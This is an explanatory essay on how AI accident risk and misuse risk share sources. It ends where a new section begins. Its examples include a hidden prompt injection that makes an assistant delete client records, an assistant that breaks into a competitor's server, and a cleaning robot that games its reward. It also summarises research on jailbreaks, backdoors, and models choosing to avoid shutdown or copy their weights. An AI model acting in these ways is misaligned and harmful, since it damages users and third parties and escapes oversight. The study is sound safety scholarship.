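# Why fast AI progress raises both accident risk and misuse risk

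## What are accident risk and misuse risk, and how sharp is the line between them?

People who study harm from artificial intelligence (AI) commonly sort it by whether anyone intended it. *Accident risk* is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in a way that neither its developer nor its user intended. *Misuse risk* is the risk that people will deliberately cause harm with an AI system. Two invented cases show the difference and how small it can be.

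An accountancy firm has an AI assistant that can open web pages, move through the firm's folders and run commands. An employee asks it to clear out old drafts, and it deletes the firm's live client records because they are in a folder called "Draft_final". At a rival firm with the same assistant, an employee asks it to look up a tax rule. One of the pages it opens contains an instruction to delete every client folder, written in white text on a white background that the employee can't see. The assistant follows the instruction. Both firms lose their client records to the same software with the same permissions, but only the second loss was intended, by whoever wrote the hidden text.

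The assistant is an *agent*, an AI system that takes many steps on its own using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. Deleting folders is one of its *capabilities*, the things a model can do when directed to, no matter who or what directs it. The white text is a *prompt injection*, hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model do what its safety training is meant to prevent, and it usually comes from the person at the keyboard. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop harmful behaviour, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or limiting access. Requiring an employee to confirm every folder deletion would have saved both firms.

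Some other terms describe how a model comes to behave badly, or who can make it do so. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. A small example is a firm that files live records under "draft". *Misalignment* is a model's tendency to pursue something other than what its developer or user intends. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Developers cannot recall such a model after release, and its safeguards are easier to remove, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international bodies.

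### Where the division comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, shaped early thinking about accident risk. The researchers strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but set these topics aside to discuss "another class of problem", accidents. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make other errors in building the system.

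"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office cleaning robot to show how a system can cause harm that nobody intended. First, the designer may have written down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will knock over a vase in its path. One rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision, which is a case of *reward hacking*, or scoring well in a way the designers did not want. Second, the designer may know what the robot should do but be able to check its work only occasionally. The robot then has to work out from a few corrections that a stray sweet wrapper is rubbish and a stray phone is not. Third, the objective may be right but the robot may have too little experience. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or take habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous.

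Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, credit this paper with setting the field's early technical agenda. The two philosophers are interested in how a discipline's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, who gets funding and whom governments treat as an expert. One definition they quote, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, still describes AI safety as research into the causes of *unintended* behaviour. Taken literally, it excludes deliberate harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would instead define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever the source of the harm.

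The usual reference for misuse is Brundage and colleagues (2018), whose definition of malicious use covers anyone who deploys AI technology, *or compromises an AI system*, to undermine someone else's security. The wording comes from Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of how it plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across most mental work. The clause about compromised systems matters for the accountants.

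In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called the split between accident risk and misuse risk "a prevailing approach in the field". They also noticed that people worried about misuse looked for lessons in biotechnology and other fields with both peaceful and hostile uses, while people worried about accidents looked to machine learning scientists and engineers.

They objected that the misuse and accident views both consider only the last link of the causal chain. People who think in terms of misuse ask how to change a malicious person's motives or cut off his access, while those who think in terms of accidents ask how to make an engineer more competent or careful. Both views assume that changing one person's conduct would lower the risk a good deal. Often it would not, because whoever took that person's place would be under the same pressures. They compared this to an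 avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than what set the snow moving.

So they added a structural perspective. *Structural risk* comes from the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use AI, rather than from a single act by a person or system. AI can change those surroundings. For example, if better data processing lets one country track another's missile submarines, the second country has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even though every system works as designed and nobody misuses anything. The surroundings can also change the AI, as when engineers under pressure from rivals or their own management accept dangers they would otherwise have refused.

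This second direction, from surroundings to AI, bears on whether accidents and misuse have common causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post by Whittlestone and a co-author, gives an example of each. Competitive pressure can lead a company to trade safety for performance, and the result looks like an accident. Researchers who want recognition or have a duty to publish can end up sharing a model that other people use to mass-produce misinformation, and the result looks like misuse. Whittlestone therefore treats structure as a way of looking at any risk. On that reading, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much structural causes contribute to a given risk.

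### How later schemes divide the ground

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind divide risks into four areas. In *misuse*, the user intentionally gets the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. *Mistakes* are harms that the system causes without knowing that its outputs would lead to them. Their example is an agent running a power grid that burns out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. *Structural risks* arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would not have prevented the harm.

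Shah and colleagues thus divide what earlier writers called accidents into misalignment and mistakes. The distinction depends on what the system "knows", a word they use very broadly. Behaviour counts as misaligned if the harm comes from a factor that the system could in principle have predicted. That includes a bias that training has made instinctive, and even a case where training has led the model to treat a harmful act as good. They draw the line there because they group risks by remedy. A hostile user calls for barriers around the capability. A system that itself works against its developer calls for better training, and for the kind of monitoring a company would apply to an employee it did not trust. Mistakes call for ordinary safety engineering, which has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare, so the paper leaves them out of its scope. That choice is sensible for catastrophes,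 but smaller mistakes can still cost money. One of the paper's remedies for mistakes is also to make the system more capable, which gives a hostile user more to work with.

Shah and colleagues say that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They imagine a misaligned system that recruits a human criminal to help copy its parameters out of the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

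The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into three classes: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include both unreliable behaviour and loss of control, which DeepMind separates. Systemic risks sound similar to structural risks but are narrower, covering effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. Bengio and colleagues discuss competition between developers elsewhere, among the difficulties of managing risk, and observe that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed first. This pressure affects both malicious use and malfunctions, which a reader could miss by looking only at the three headings.

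Their glossary does treat accidents and misuse together. It defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and robustness as safe behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attack.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the testers of the accountants' assistant had told the vendor before launch that the software sometimes deletes the wrong folder, and the managers had read the report but shipped anyway because of a competitor's launch date. The harm would still fall under accident risk as defined above, not misuse, because nobody used the assistant to destroy records and neither the vendor nor the user wanted them gone. Yet most people would be reluctant to tell the client that it was an accident.

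A commenter under Whittlestone's post offers a finer scale, borrowed from law. It runs from intent down through *oblique intent* (the person knows that the side effect will happen), *recklessness* (knows that it may) and *negligence* (should have known) to accident proper, which nobody could have expected the person to foresee. The vendor is reckless on this scale. The fatal Uber crash of 2018, in which engineers had purposely turned off the self-driving car's emergency brake, raises the same difficulty. The scale grades a person's fault, whereas accident risk as defined above depends only on whether the developer or the user intended what the system did, so a person can be at fault for an event that still counts as an accident. Amodei and colleagues included carelessness about the learning process in their definition, so the technical term never implied that the designers were blameless.

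The assistant that reads the white text and deletes its own user's records is harder to classify, because it meets both definitions word for word. The system behaves as neither its developer nor its user intended, and a person is deliberately using it to do harm. DeepMind's definition fits this case poorly because it treats the user as the misuser. Here the user is the victim, and the person who intends the harm has no account with the vendor and never types anything to the model. Brundage and colleagues' phrase about compromising an AI system fits better, since it describes exactly what the person who wrote the white text did. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues supports both readings, because it defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, and malicious use as using something to cause harm on purpose.

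It seems best to call this misuse, since somebody meant the records to disappear. But the label is little help in deciding what to fix. If the vendor's engineers looked only for the culprit, they would find an anonymous web page, and the assistant would still treat any text it reads as a possible instruction.

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant for a competitor's price list, expecting it to read the competitor's website. The list isn't there, so the assistant finds a weak password on the competitor's server, logs in and copies the file. To the competitor this is a burglary, and the server's records might not show whether a person ordered it. Since nobody did, it falls under accident risk, although "accident" is a poor word for a series of purposeful steps. In DeepMind's terms, it is misalignment if the system could have predicted that its developer would object, and a mistake otherwise.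 AI agents did broadly similar things in several incidents in 2026.

The assistant got into the server using the same capability a thief would have wanted from it. The harm depends on the system being able to break in, regardless of who directs it. This is why capability is defined without reference to anyone's purpose.

### Does the word "accident" excuse too much?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, posted on the forum LessWrong, AI safety researcher David Krueger (2023) criticizes the distinction as applied to existential risk ("x-risk"), the possibility that AI causes human extinction or something similarly irreversible. He argues that calling such an outcome an accident absolves the people who researched, built or deployed the technology, when they should have known better and some almost certainly did. He doesn't accept good intentions as an excuse. He also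 argues that calling it misuse implies someone intended it, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects something in between, where people who are "somewhat selfish" accept a little existential risk for a large personal gain. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural in this sense, and compares it to climate change.

Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, interpreted the words the opposite way. He replied in the same thread that when a product fails, the word "accident" invites blame. People speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, for example, and hold Boeing responsible for them. To Shah, "structural" sounded as if the system was at fault and no company had done wrong. Krueger granted that this was a good point, but he worried that without the structural description, people would conclude that developers need only be more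 careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, defended the distinction because he needs it to explain one kind of risk to newcomers. An AGI might kill everyone even though the people who switched it on did not want that, or it might do so because they did. In his experience, newcomers keep assuming he means the second case even after he has told them many times that he means the first, so he needs a word for the first. He argued that people can still be to blame for an accident, as when a driver shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and accidentally drives through the front door of an IKEA. He also cited the official commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States, which assigned plenty of blame. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident.

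Much of this disagreement is about the word "accident", and it goes away if the word refers to what the developer and user intended and implies nothing about fault or foresight. The rest is about which harms the two terms cover. Byrnes came to agree that accident and misuse are not a good dichotomy for existential risk. In his counterexample, two countries go to war with an AGI on each side, both systems do what their generals want, and humanity dies in the crossfire. In his terms, that is neither an accident nor misuse. Another participant, Rob Bensinger, raised the case of a would-be dictator who has bad intentions but loses control of his AI, causing a disaster he did not choose. Bensinger would call this an accident, because what someone wants from an AI makes no difference if he can't steer it. So some harms fit neither term and others could fit both, and Krueger is right that people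 who treat the pair as exhaustive will tend to overlook incentives. But his argument does not show that the terms are useless for the cases they do fit. He allowed that the distinction was likely a useful simplification in the 2016 paper, given that the paper's purpose was to show that misuse is not the only danger.

Some writers go further than Krueger. Richard Ngo, for example, has proposed dropping the distinction. One reason to keep it is that one risk can rise while the other falls, which a single term for both would obscure. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though some approaches could in principle avoid this.

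Accident risk and misuse risk differ fairly sharply in whether anyone meant the harm, but that difference explains very little about how the harm became possible. The claim to test is that both risks come largely from the same sources: flaws in AI systems that either chance or an attacker can trigger, capabilities that advance faster than safety training, releases that come before enough testing, and competition that makes developers less careful in general. The two risks could share these sources and still be different, just as smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, but a doctor still has to find out which one a patient has because the treatments differ.

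## How can one flaw cause an accident and also serve an attacker?

Computer engineers worked on this question long before anyone asked it about AI. In 1980 two professional bodies set up a joint committee to agree on terms for how computer systems go wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, presented a mature version of that vocabulary in 2004. Dependability specialists had mostly studied unintended faults, while security specialists had concentrated on keeping information secret. By 2004 each group had found that it was covering only part of the problem, so the paper gives one scheme for both.

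### From fault to failure

In this scheme, a *fault* causes an *error*, which is a wrong state inside the system. If the error leads to users getting incorrect service, the system has had a *failure*.

The accountants' assistant can illustrate the whole chain from fault to error to failure. Suppose it can't reliably tell its user's instructions from any other text it reads. This fault may have no effect for months, because most invoices don't contain instructions. Then a client forwards an old email in which one colleague asks another to delete last year's folder. The assistant adds the deletion to its own task list, and the list is now in error. If the firm makes a person confirm every deletion, the error goes no further. Otherwise the assistant deletes the folder, which is a failure.

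Nobody in this story meant to harm the firm. If the assistant had read the web page with the white text instead of the client's email, the same weakness would have led to the same wrong task list and the same lost folder. The only differences would be the text that triggered the weakness and the motives of whoever wrote it.

Avižienis and colleagues use "fault" both for the weakness inside a system and for the outside event that sets it off. They define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system. The external fault need not be malicious, and they note the similarity between a break-in and a burst of radiation that reaches a circuit because the designer left out the shielding. To keep the two kinds of fault apart, we can call the weakness a *flaw*, meaning a property of a system that can lead it to do harm once something triggers it, and the outside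 event a *trigger*. From here on, "vulnerability" has the narrower meaning usual in security work, a flaw that an attacker can trigger on purpose. A *failure mode* is a particular way a system goes wrong without anyone trying to make it. Obeying stray text is a failure mode of the assistant, and the flaw behind it is also a vulnerability.

Developers introduce most vulnerabilities in ordinary software without meaning any harm. The typical example in the 2004 paper is an unchecked buffer, where a programmer forgot to make sure that incoming data would fit in the space set aside for it. An unusually long name might then crash the program, and an attacker who chooses the excess data carefully may be able to take the program over. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, one of which is malice. They treat the programmer's mistake and the attacker's use of it as two different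 faults in one chain, the first non-malicious and the second malicious. Their classification also covers flaws that developers knowingly leave in to save money or make a product easier to use.

Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, applied this separation to AI. They coded the human intention behind each failure separately from its consequences, how preventable it was, and the stage of development at which it entered the system. They gave one event two codes for intention: the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index dropped by about 9% for 36 minutes. Scott and Yampolskiy coded the crash as accidental because the trading programs were poorly prepared for large volumes of strategically placed trades, and as malicious because they attributed those trades to malice.

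### One in a million

Suppose a flaw shows itself once in a million ordinary uses. Before release, testers try the system 1,000 times. Their chance of seeing the failure at least once is

$$1-(1-0.000001)^{1000}\approx 0.001,$$

or about 0.1%, so they will almost certainly report that nothing went wrong. The company releases the system, people use it 100 million times a day, and the failure happens about 100 times a day.

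The testers missed the failure because it was rare, not because they were careless. With 95% confidence, 1,000 uses without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 0.3%. At 100 million uses a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 failures daily. The testers would have needed about three million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million failure at least once.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that an attacker is in a different position. A failure that would happen by chance once in a million times may happen every time for somebody who controls what triggers it. If a certain sentence sets off the flaw, the attacker sends that sentence, however rarely other people would write it.

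The attacker has to find the sentence first, and someone trying inputs blindly would need a million attempts on average. But with 100 accidental failures a day, some users will notice what they had typed and post it online, where anyone can copy it. Attackers can therefore learn where a vulnerability is from an accident. Developers can also learn from a public attack about a failure mode that ordinary users would have run into later.

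Whether an attacker can trigger a rare failure every time depends on what causes it. A failure rate of one in a million might mean that one input in a million always causes the failure, in which case an attacker who knows that input succeeds at every attempt. It might instead mean that the system is partly random and any input has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the failure. Then the attacker can only keep trying, like everybody else. Language models, which write text in reply to written requests, fall somewhere between these extremes. They choose their words partly at random, but some requests are far more likely than others to get a harmful answer. If a request works one time in a hundred, an attacker who sends it 500 times has a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

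### Testing for the average and testing for the worst

This difference between chance and an attacker leads to two ways of measuring how dangerous a system is. Let $L(x)$ be the loss, meaning the harm done when the system receives input $x$. In ordinary use, inputs arrive with certain frequencies, which together form a distribution $D$. The average-case risk is the expected loss over that distribution:

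$$R_{\text{average}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[L(x)].$$

Attackers do not draw their inputs from $D$. They pick the most damaging one from the set $A$ of inputs they are able to supply, so the worst-case risk is

$$R_{\text{worst}}=\max_{x\in A}L(x).$$

If one input in a million causes a $1 million loss and the rest cause none, the average loss is $1 per use and the worst-case loss is $1 million. A fix that makes the bad input half as common in ordinary use cuts the average loss to 50 cents. The worst-case loss stays at $1 million until the developer removes the flaw or prevents attackers from submitting that input.

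Qi and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of developers' goals. To prevent accidents, developers usually choose a model with a low average loss. To defend against attackers, they face a *minimax* problem, where they choose the model that minimises the loss and the attacker then chooses the input that maximises it. Qi and colleagues class the usual safety training of language models as an average-case method, even though much of it concerns misuse. Companies collect a large set of forbidden requests and train the model to be less likely to comply with them. This lowers the risk from similar requests, but an attacker will look for one that isn't similar.

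Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference between accidents and attacks with a message sent over a noisy line. The line's flaw is that messages can be changed on the way, either by noise or by an attacker. To detect changes, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes and compares. A 32-bit checksum will match a randomly scrambled message only about once in four billion times, so it catches nearly all errors caused by noise. But it doesn't stop an attacker, who can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. To protect against that, the sender needs a code that nobody can compute without a secret key.

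Qi and colleagues argue that safety training and content filters reduce accidental harm even though jailbreaks get around them, and that people should judge protection against accidents separately from protection against attacks. Attack researchers can be too quick to conclude from such cases that a broken defence is worthless, since one successful attack is often enough in their field to discredit a safeguard. Qi and colleagues also admit that the line between ordinary and hostile use is blurred, because many people feed strange inputs to a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun.

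An estimate of average-case risk is only as accurate as the guess about $D$, and people's habits change after a release. For worst-case risk, someone has to decide what goes into $A$, and nobody can try every input. A tester can report only the worst input found so far, which may be much milder than the worst one that exists. A larger sample narrows the uncertainty about average-case risk in a known way, but a week of failed attacks doesn't do the same for worst-case risk, because the next attacker may have a better idea.

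### What errors in noise reveal about attacks

Researchers have worked out how the rate of chance errors in image classifiers, programs that label pictures, relates to how easy they are to attack. A classifier may label a photograph correctly, then mislabel it after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Researchers call the changed picture an *adversarial example*. Classifiers also make mistakes when a picture is grainy or blurred, and for some years different groups of researchers studied the two problems. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that both problems come from the same phenomenon.

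Their argument treats a picture as a point in space, with one dimension for each pixel value. A 224-by-224-pixel colour picture has 150,528 values. Gaussian noise shifts each value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. Suppose the classifier mislabels a share $m$ of the noisy copies. The question is how far the original picture is from the nearest point the classifier gets wrong.

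Assume first that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, like a wall. Then only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall can cause a mistake. However many dimensions the picture has, that part is a single draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. If the wall is at distance $d$, a noisy copy ends up behind it whenever this one draw exceeds $d$. Writing $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below $t$, we get

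$$m=\Phi(-d/s),\qquad\text{and so}\qquad d=-s\,\Phi^{-1}(m).$$

With $s=0.1$ and $m=1\%$, the inverse normal $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about $-2.33$, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away from the original. The distance from the original to a noisy copy is typically $s$ times the square root of the number of values, here $0.1\times\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 38.8. Noisy copies still get the right label 99 times out of 100, although there is an error more than 160 times closer to the original.

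This is possible because almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary where errors begin, while an attacker moves straight toward it. In three dimensions, noise with $s=0.1$ has a typical length of only 0.17 and rarely reaches the boundary, so everyday intuition is a poor guide to higher dimensions. In an example from Ford and colleagues, a small picture with 3,072 values, the noise has a length of about 5.54, so an error 0.23 away from the original is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

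The formula also shows that reducing chance failures hinders an attacker only a little. Suppose better training cuts the error rate under the same noise from 1% to one in a million. Accidents of this kind become 10,000 times rarer, and a test with 1,000 noisy copies will almost certainly find no errors. But the distance to the nearest error only roughly doubles, from 0.23 to about 0.48, which is still about 80 times shorter than the typical noise.

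The formula assumes a flat boundary, which real classifiers don't have, so the researchers tested how well it fits several models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard picture collections. For each test picture, they found the amount of noise that produced a 1% error rate. Then they searched for the nearest error by repeatedly nudging the pixels in the direction that most increased the model's mistake. Most results lay close to the formula's prediction. In one example, an ImageNet model mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture for a miniature poodle. The formula put the nearest "poodle" at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, where the model classified the panda as an indri, a kind of lemur. The formula was about right for poodles, but the poodle error rate alone would have made the picture seem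 much safer than it was.

Ford and colleagues add a theorem that does not need the flat wall, the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*. Suppose a share $m$ of the noisy copies, less than half, falls inside a set of errors of any shape. Then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(m)$ of an error. This is the same expression as before, because a flat wall is the shape that keeps the noisy copies as far from errors as possible. With the numbers above, at least half of the grainy pictures must be within 0.23 of an error, and no design can change that while the error rate stays at 1%.

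The theorem is about the noisy copies, but an attacker usually starts from the clean original. Suppose a classifier is right about every point within 38.96 of the original picture and wrong about everything further out. The length of the noise varies slightly from copy to copy, and in about 1% of copies it is long enough to cross that boundary. A typical noisy copy is then within about 0.16 of an error, as the theorem requires, but the original is 38.96 away from the nearest error, so no small change to it will fool the classifier. Inferring attacks on the clean picture from errors in noise therefore depends on the boundary being roughly flat near that picture, which researchers have to measure.

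Ford and colleagues found a strong link between how well a model resists small attacks and how well it handles noise, with at least one exception in the models they tested. A classifier of handwritten digits, trained on adversarial examples, had become more robust to small attacks without getting better at handling noise. They explain that this model violates the flat-boundary assumption.

If noise errors and adversarial examples have a common source, a method that reduces one should usually reduce the other, and the experiments mostly showed this. Models trained on adversarial examples made fewer errors on noisy pictures, and models trained on noisy pictures became moderately harder to attack. Several published defences that later proved ineffective against attackers had also failed to improve accuracy on noisy pictures, so a simple noise test could have exposed their weakness. But both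 kinds of training made models worse at recognising pictures with fog or low contrast. On the most severe contrast test, the model trained on adversarial examples was right 55% of the time, compared with 85% for the ordinary model.

Small changes can also cause large errors without an attacker. One ImageNet model classified 57% of very noisy pictures correctly when the researchers added the noise directly in the computer's memory. It classified only 10% correctly on the public version of the same test, which stores the pictures as compressed JPEG files. The two versions are hard for a person to tell apart. JPEG compression alone changed the model's label for one picture from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine".

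### Predicting rare failures of language models

Developers of language models face the one-in-a-million problem because they test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, and then the public sends it billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures in a large set of requests from a small set with no failures. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

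The method uses the randomness in a model's answers. For each test request, it estimates an *elicitation probability*, the chance that an answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A test that looks at one answer per request might record a thousand refusals and nothing else. The elicitation probabilities show that some of those requests were much more likely than others to produce the behaviour.

Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so researchers need to see how quickly the probabilities rise among them. In a set of 1,000 requests, the tenth highest probability marks roughly the top 1%, and the highest marks the top 0.1%. If the increase between them follows a regular pattern, researchers can extend it to estimate the probability at the top 0.001%, which is about the highest to expect among 100,000 requests.

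To find the pattern, the researchers convert each probability $p$ into a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Let $\psi_n$ be the score that only one request in $n$ exceeds. A branch of statistics that deals with extremes gives reasons to expect that, for large $n$,

$$\log(1/n)\approx a\psi_n+b,$$

which is a straight line. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and read off the scores for much larger $n$. The line is an assumption about one family of distributions, called Gumbel, and with only ten points to fit, a few unusual requests can tilt it.

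The requests in the misuse experiments asked how to make ten chemical and nine biological substances, all dangerous. A version of Claude without the usual refusal training wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 of these and used the results to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The average forecast was off by a factor of about 50. For most of these experiments, though, the target was the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is usually tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on extremes. Larger tests improved the forecasts, which came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases when Jones and colleagues used 900 requests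 to forecast for 90,000.

One exact sentence is an odd target because a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. In a smaller, more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled many full answers to each request and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. They looked only at substances for which no request in the test had worked more than half the time. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether some request in the larger set would work more than half the time. A developer might reasonably want more accurate forecasts before a release, and a keyword doesn't prove that the instructions would work.

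The researchers also calculated the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would be harmful. If request $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, and each request gets one answer, that chance is

$$1-\prod_i(1-p_i).$$

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when each request looks safe on its own. If each of 500,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is over 99%.

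Another set of experiments involved no attacker. Companies that build products on a language model usually give it a *system prompt*, a standing instruction such as "you are a health assistant". The researchers generated 100,000 of these for different jobs and personalities, any of which an ordinary developer might write in good faith. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as gaining power, avoiding being switched off or copying its own parameters elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the bell-curve method. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had pushed that probability above one half, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, a much weaker advantage.

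The same method therefore gave useful forecasts for both harmful requests and misaligned actions under innocent instructions. This suggests that the two kinds of failure are rare in a similar way and that a developer can look for both with the same tools. It doesn't show that they have the same cause inside the model, because the study didn't compare the flaws behind them.

The forecasts also assume that a misuser draws requests from a fixed set. Jones and colleagues say they did not study attackers who adapt, or any other change between test requests and those in use. A person who sees a request fail will rewrite it, and the tenth version may be unlike anything in the set. They estimated the extreme end of the average case, which is closer to the worst case than an ordinary test gets but can still fall well short of it.

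Scale is another reason to treat the forecasts with caution. The largest covered about a thousand times as many requests as the tests behind them, whereas going from 1,000 test requests to a billion in use would mean a factor of a million. The researchers think their line would extend that far with little trouble, but in another of their experiments the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further ahead they extended. That experiment concerned *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The researchers used the forecasts to decide whether a cheap model or an expensive one should write the attacks on a fixed budget. This method identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the difference between the options was large, it was right 79% of the time. A real attacker with a limited budget could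 make the same calculation.

### Flaws that only an attacker can use, and failures that attackers can't

Some dangers come only from attackers. Qi and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both discuss *data poisoning*, in which an attacker slips altered examples into the material a model learns from. This can create a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Suppose the trigger is a random string of twelve letters and digits, one of nearly five billion billion possibilities. If people used the model 100 million times a day and typed a new random string each time, they would hit the right one about once in 130 million years. The average-case risk from this flaw is practically zero, and ordinary testing will not find it, but whoever planted it can use it at will.

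Stealing a model's parameters similarly requires a weakness in the company's servers, and the model itself may be working perfectly. Attackers can also question a model in ways designed to make it repeat confidential records from its training data. A model might output such a record by chance, but recovering large amounts takes deliberate effort. Making a model behave better in ordinary use would do little to stop any of these attacks. Defending against them takes server security, checks on where training data came from, and other work that a researcher concerned only with accidents might never do.

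In other cases, a flaw can cause an accident but is of no use to an attacker. If the accountants' assistant rounds a figure wrongly in a client's tax return, the client may pay a penalty, but it is hard to see who would profit from causing the mistake. Other flaws are too unreliable to exploit. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault *elusive* when nobody can systematically reproduce the conditions that trigger it, for instance because it depends on a rare combination of outside requests and the system's internal state. They say that most of the faults left in large, complex software are of this kind. Such a fault can bring down a service and then not recur when engineers try to reproduce it, and an attacker would have the same trouble triggering it.

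When a flaw causes errors only under rare conditions, that rarity offers protection only until someone learns to create those conditions. For example, computer memory occasionally produces errors when it gets too hot. The 2004 paper mentions an attacker who heats the memory with a hairdryer so that the resulting errors let a program get past the computer's security rules.

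## Why does training leave models both unreliable and exploitable?

An engineer can fix an unchecked buffer by adding the missing check to one line of code, but a language model has no equivalent line to fix because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters. A training program adjusts these automatically, using examples and scoring that the developers choose. A model can do well on every example and score and still have learned something its developers didn't want.

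### How developers train a language model

Training begins with prediction, in a stage known as *pretraining*. The training program feeds the model text from web pages, books and code, and the model gives a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. If it gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, its loss is

$$-\log p,$$

which is 0 when $p$ is 1 and about 4.6 when $p$ is 1%. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To predict well, a model has to pick up grammar, facts, arithmetic and the ways different people write, swindlers included. The loss is calculated in the same way for a forged invoice as for a tax guide.

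In *fine-tuning*, developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully and refuses dangerous requests. The developers have a rule in mind, but the model gets only the examples, and more than one rule fits those examples.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, and a score determines which kinds of answer become more likely. The score can come from people's ratings, from another AI model's ratings or from an automatic check such as running a program against tests, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains. Rating every answer by hand would take too long, so developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. If the reward model scores two answers $r_A$ and $r_B$, it predicts that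 people will prefer A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. The training program then adjusts the main model to raise

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}),$$

where the first term is the average score and the KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its old behaviour. Nothing in the formula refers to whether an answer is true or safe, except so far as the score reflects it. An answer that would fool the raters earns as much as one that deserves their approval.

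### Many models fit the same data

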